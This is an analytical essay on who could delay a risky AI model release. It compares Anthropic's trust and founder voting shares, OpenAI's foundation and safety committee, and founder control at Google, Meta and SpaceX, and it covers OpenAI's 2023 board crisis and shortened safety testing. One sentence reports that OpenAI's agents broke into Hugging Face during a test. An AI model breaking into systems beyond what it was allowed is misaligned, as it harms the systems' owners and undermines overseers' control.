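News reports usually say, correctly, that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but they omit the condition on the fourth. According to Head Topics, the founders will probably control the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, on this committee. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust can therefore fill three seats, one short of a majority, without the founders' approval.

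### A release that a revenue target demands

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) imagines a company that has promised customers a new model this quarter. Its safety team wants more tests, which would delay the release and make the company miss its revenue target. Sharma asks who could insist on the delay if the chief executive objected.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment and the plan for a release are good enough. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the board. If the trust's three directors wanted a delay and the founders' three did not, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with management, the trust could not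 remove them without the nominating committee's consent. The trust could replace one of its own three directors for giving in, but changing a company's board takes longer than releasing a model.

The trust has a direct veto in one situation. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. A veto is useful here because every company in a race can argue that its rivals would create the danger anyway.

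Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the current version of the same safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this criticism and Dario Amodei's reply, in which Amodei lists decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait when its leaders want to, but not what would happen if the trust wanted to wait and they did not.

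The founders may also be able to remove the trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* disclosed in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how much protection remained. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) later reported that all seven founders would have to agree, along with a majority of shareholder votes. A single founder could therefore save the trust. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

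Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend the trust in court. To enforce its terms, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Buying that many shares would cost tens of billions of dollars.

OpenAI has a more direct check, at least on paper. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto company actions related to safety and security without first replacing any directors. That power should cover a dangerous release. The committee's members still have to be willing to use the veto against colleagues, although the attorneys general could intervene if the foundation kept directors who ignored the mission.

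| Company | Who controls board elections | Who could stop a release if the chief executive objected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or a majority of the board |
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders | Four of the seven directors, or the trust alone in the one situation above |
| Google | Its two founders, who hold about half the votes | A majority of the board |
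| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A majority of the board, which Zuckerberg could replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | A majority of the board, which Musk could replace |

A power to stop releases would still not prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had sought permission for a release.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that safeguards at one or two companies would help society much, because less careful rivals would take the business those companies turned down. A legal requirement could address this. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that the law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Anthropic already has one, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But a committee needs the power to block a decision, so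 the proposal would help most if it gave every committee that power.

### Founders with extra votes

Google, Meta and SpaceX rely on founders instead of trustees. Before Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, promised investors that they would not run the company for quarterly results. They wrote that a management team distracted by short-term targets was "as pointless as a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". To protect themselves, they kept shares with ten votes each and sold the public shares with one. With ten votes a share against everyone else's one, someone who owns just over 9% of a company has half the votes. Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, and SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also concentrated power with Musk.

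Anthropic's founders have gone further than Page and Brin in separating votes from ownership. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. They decide by majority how to vote it. Together they own about 9% of Anthropic's stock, based on the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). They would keep the 50.1% even if they sold most of their stock and had little money at stake in the company, whereas Page and Brin would lose votes by selling most of theirs.

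Control by seven people might still be safer than control by one. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* (2026) casts doubt on this, citing former employees who told the columnist that colleagues found it hard to question the company's view of existential risk. Those accounts are few and anonymous, but the seven have worked together for a decade, which makes them less likely to disagree than seven strangers, and each holds a stake worth about $20 billion.

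Shares with extra votes protect a founder from impatient shareholders, but also from shareholders who want more safety. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. If every share had carried one vote, those investors would have had a better chance of forcing a change earlier, though many shareholders may have preferred the advertising revenue.

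The founders' votes protected Google from outside investors but did not give its AI researchers independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about a more autonomous legal structure for DeepMind. Google kept control of the laboratory.

Research gives mixed support to the idea that special voting shares help companies take a longer view. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that investors value companies with such shares more highly than similar companies when they first list, but that the advantage fades over the following years. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that the further insiders' votes exceeded their share of ownership, the more chief executives earned and the more often they made acquisitions that shareholders disliked. Investors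 may come to regret their early trust in a founder's vision. Neither study measured accidents or harm to the public.

Anthropic's Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left, and the board will then split into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms. An investor who wanted to replace a majority of the board would normally have to win two annual elections. This gives directors time to pursue a plan that shareholders dislike, but also to continue with a dangerous one.

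### Money from the stock market

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the public offering raised a record $81.3 billion and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares without general voting rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after banks bought extra shares. The seven companies included Google and Nvidia, which sell Anthropic computing power or chips and will sell more if it grows quickly.

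This much money makes a delay easier to afford. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The new money brings the total to nearly $250 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since. Zinner reports that about $71 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so it could pay them more than three times over without selling anything. It would also keep earning money from its existing models during a delay. In the launch-date model, a company with other income waits longer for the same reason.

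Anthropic's spending commitments for later years, however, put pressure on it to keep growing. It has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is more than thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company could postpone one model by 90 days, but it could not meet those bills for long if it stopped growing.

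The listing also lets almost everyone at the company see the value of their stock change each day. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each on average, and they could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. If the share price fell 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion, while the trustees would lose no money.

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock, or about 1.4% of their holdings. In the earlier example from Stein's model, a manager who expected to sell 5% of their shares would inflate earnings until an extra dollar today cost $1.45 next year, but one who expected to sell 1.4% would stop at $1.19. The founders' votes also protect them from a takeover. But in Stein's model, the pressure to inflate earnings also comes from the need to sell new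 shares, and Anthropic will probably have to raise more money to build all the computing capacity it has ordered.

At the opening of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a weaker commitment in the company's filing, where most of the plan for pacing depends on the whole industry taking part. The two statements can be consistent if Anthropic would delay a particular model by itself but would not slow its overall progress while rivals kept going. Slowing overall progress alone would be much harder for a company that believes it must stay near the front to influence safety.

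OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own listing in June 2026. Altman said in September that the company had delayed it, and Business Today reports that the stated reason was safety concerns. A delay spares OpenAI's leaders the pressure of a daily share price, but they still depend on private investors, who had already gotten the profit cap removed.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used the full power its structure gave it, dismissing Altman as chief executive and removing him from the board. It accused him of not being "consistently candid" with directors, who had learned of ChatGPT's public release only after it happened. Fried and Reiter think worries about haste and safety were part of the reason, though personal conflicts may have mattered too.

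Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the legal right to do this. When a senior manager protested that directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) notes that many of them held valuable stock. On November 22, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and all but one of the remaining directors gave up their seats.

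The usual lesson is that directors who guard a mission are too weak to resist financial pressure. Fried and Reiter add that such directors can also go too far. In their view, OpenAI's board endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted, because Altman stayed while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two executives with a reputation for caution, later left to start competing companies.

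Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission. This worked without open conflict for two decades. In 2021, the directors announced that they would end the contract of the company's Israeli licensee because it sold ice cream in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, which left the directors further from their goal than before.

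Two cases are too few to show how often such boards fail, and the twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's count in the arrangement's favor. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's case is still a serious warning for Anthropic. Anthropic's top lawyer told worried investors in 2023 that the same thing could not happen there, and the company's legal structure is different. But OpenAI's employees, not its legal structure, defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees are just as free to leave and have far more money at stake.

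A board might handle a launch delay better if it prepared for one. Sharma suggests that directors estimate the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills, customer contracts and staff pay, before they approve a launch date. Employees would have less reason to revolt against a delay if they knew in advance that it would not ruin them.

### How long companies spent on tests

OpenAI's testing schedules are a rough test of whether a profit cap and a nonprofit board slow a company down. The company spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test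 a new model now had only days.

The cap on investors' profits was in force throughout, and the nonprofit still controlled the company, although most of its directors had changed after Altman's return. Competition had become much stronger, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual conference, where Google was widely expected to announce new AI products. Part of the difference may be harmless, since GPT-4o was a smaller step beyond its predecessor than GPT-4 had been, and automated tests had improved. Still, the reports make it hard to argue that the cap protected the safety team from the pressure of a launch date.

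Companies under founder control have also released models before explaining how safe they were. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the early version as experimental, and published its safety documentation weeks later. Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report. A late report prevents outsiders from checking a company's safety tests before people start using the model, though it does not prove that the company skipped them.

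### Judging owners by their models

Safety tests of the companies' models are a poor way to judge these arrangements. If a model from OpenAI, which has a foundation, did best in a test, one from Anthropic, which has a trust, came second, and one from Google, whose founders have extra votes, came last, that ranking would not by itself show that a foundation makes AI safer than a trust does, or that founders with extra votes do worst.

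A single company can release models that differ a lot in size and training. If two Google models got very different results in the same test, ownership could not explain the gap, because the company's founders, shareholders and voting rights would be the same for both. Differences in size and training could explain it, and they could also explain the gaps between companies.

Following one company through a change of ownership would be a better test. Researchers could compare Anthropic's models and testing schedules from before November 2026 with later ones, looking especially at quarters when the company was about to miss a revenue forecast. They would need to allow for improvements in training and for what rivals were doing.
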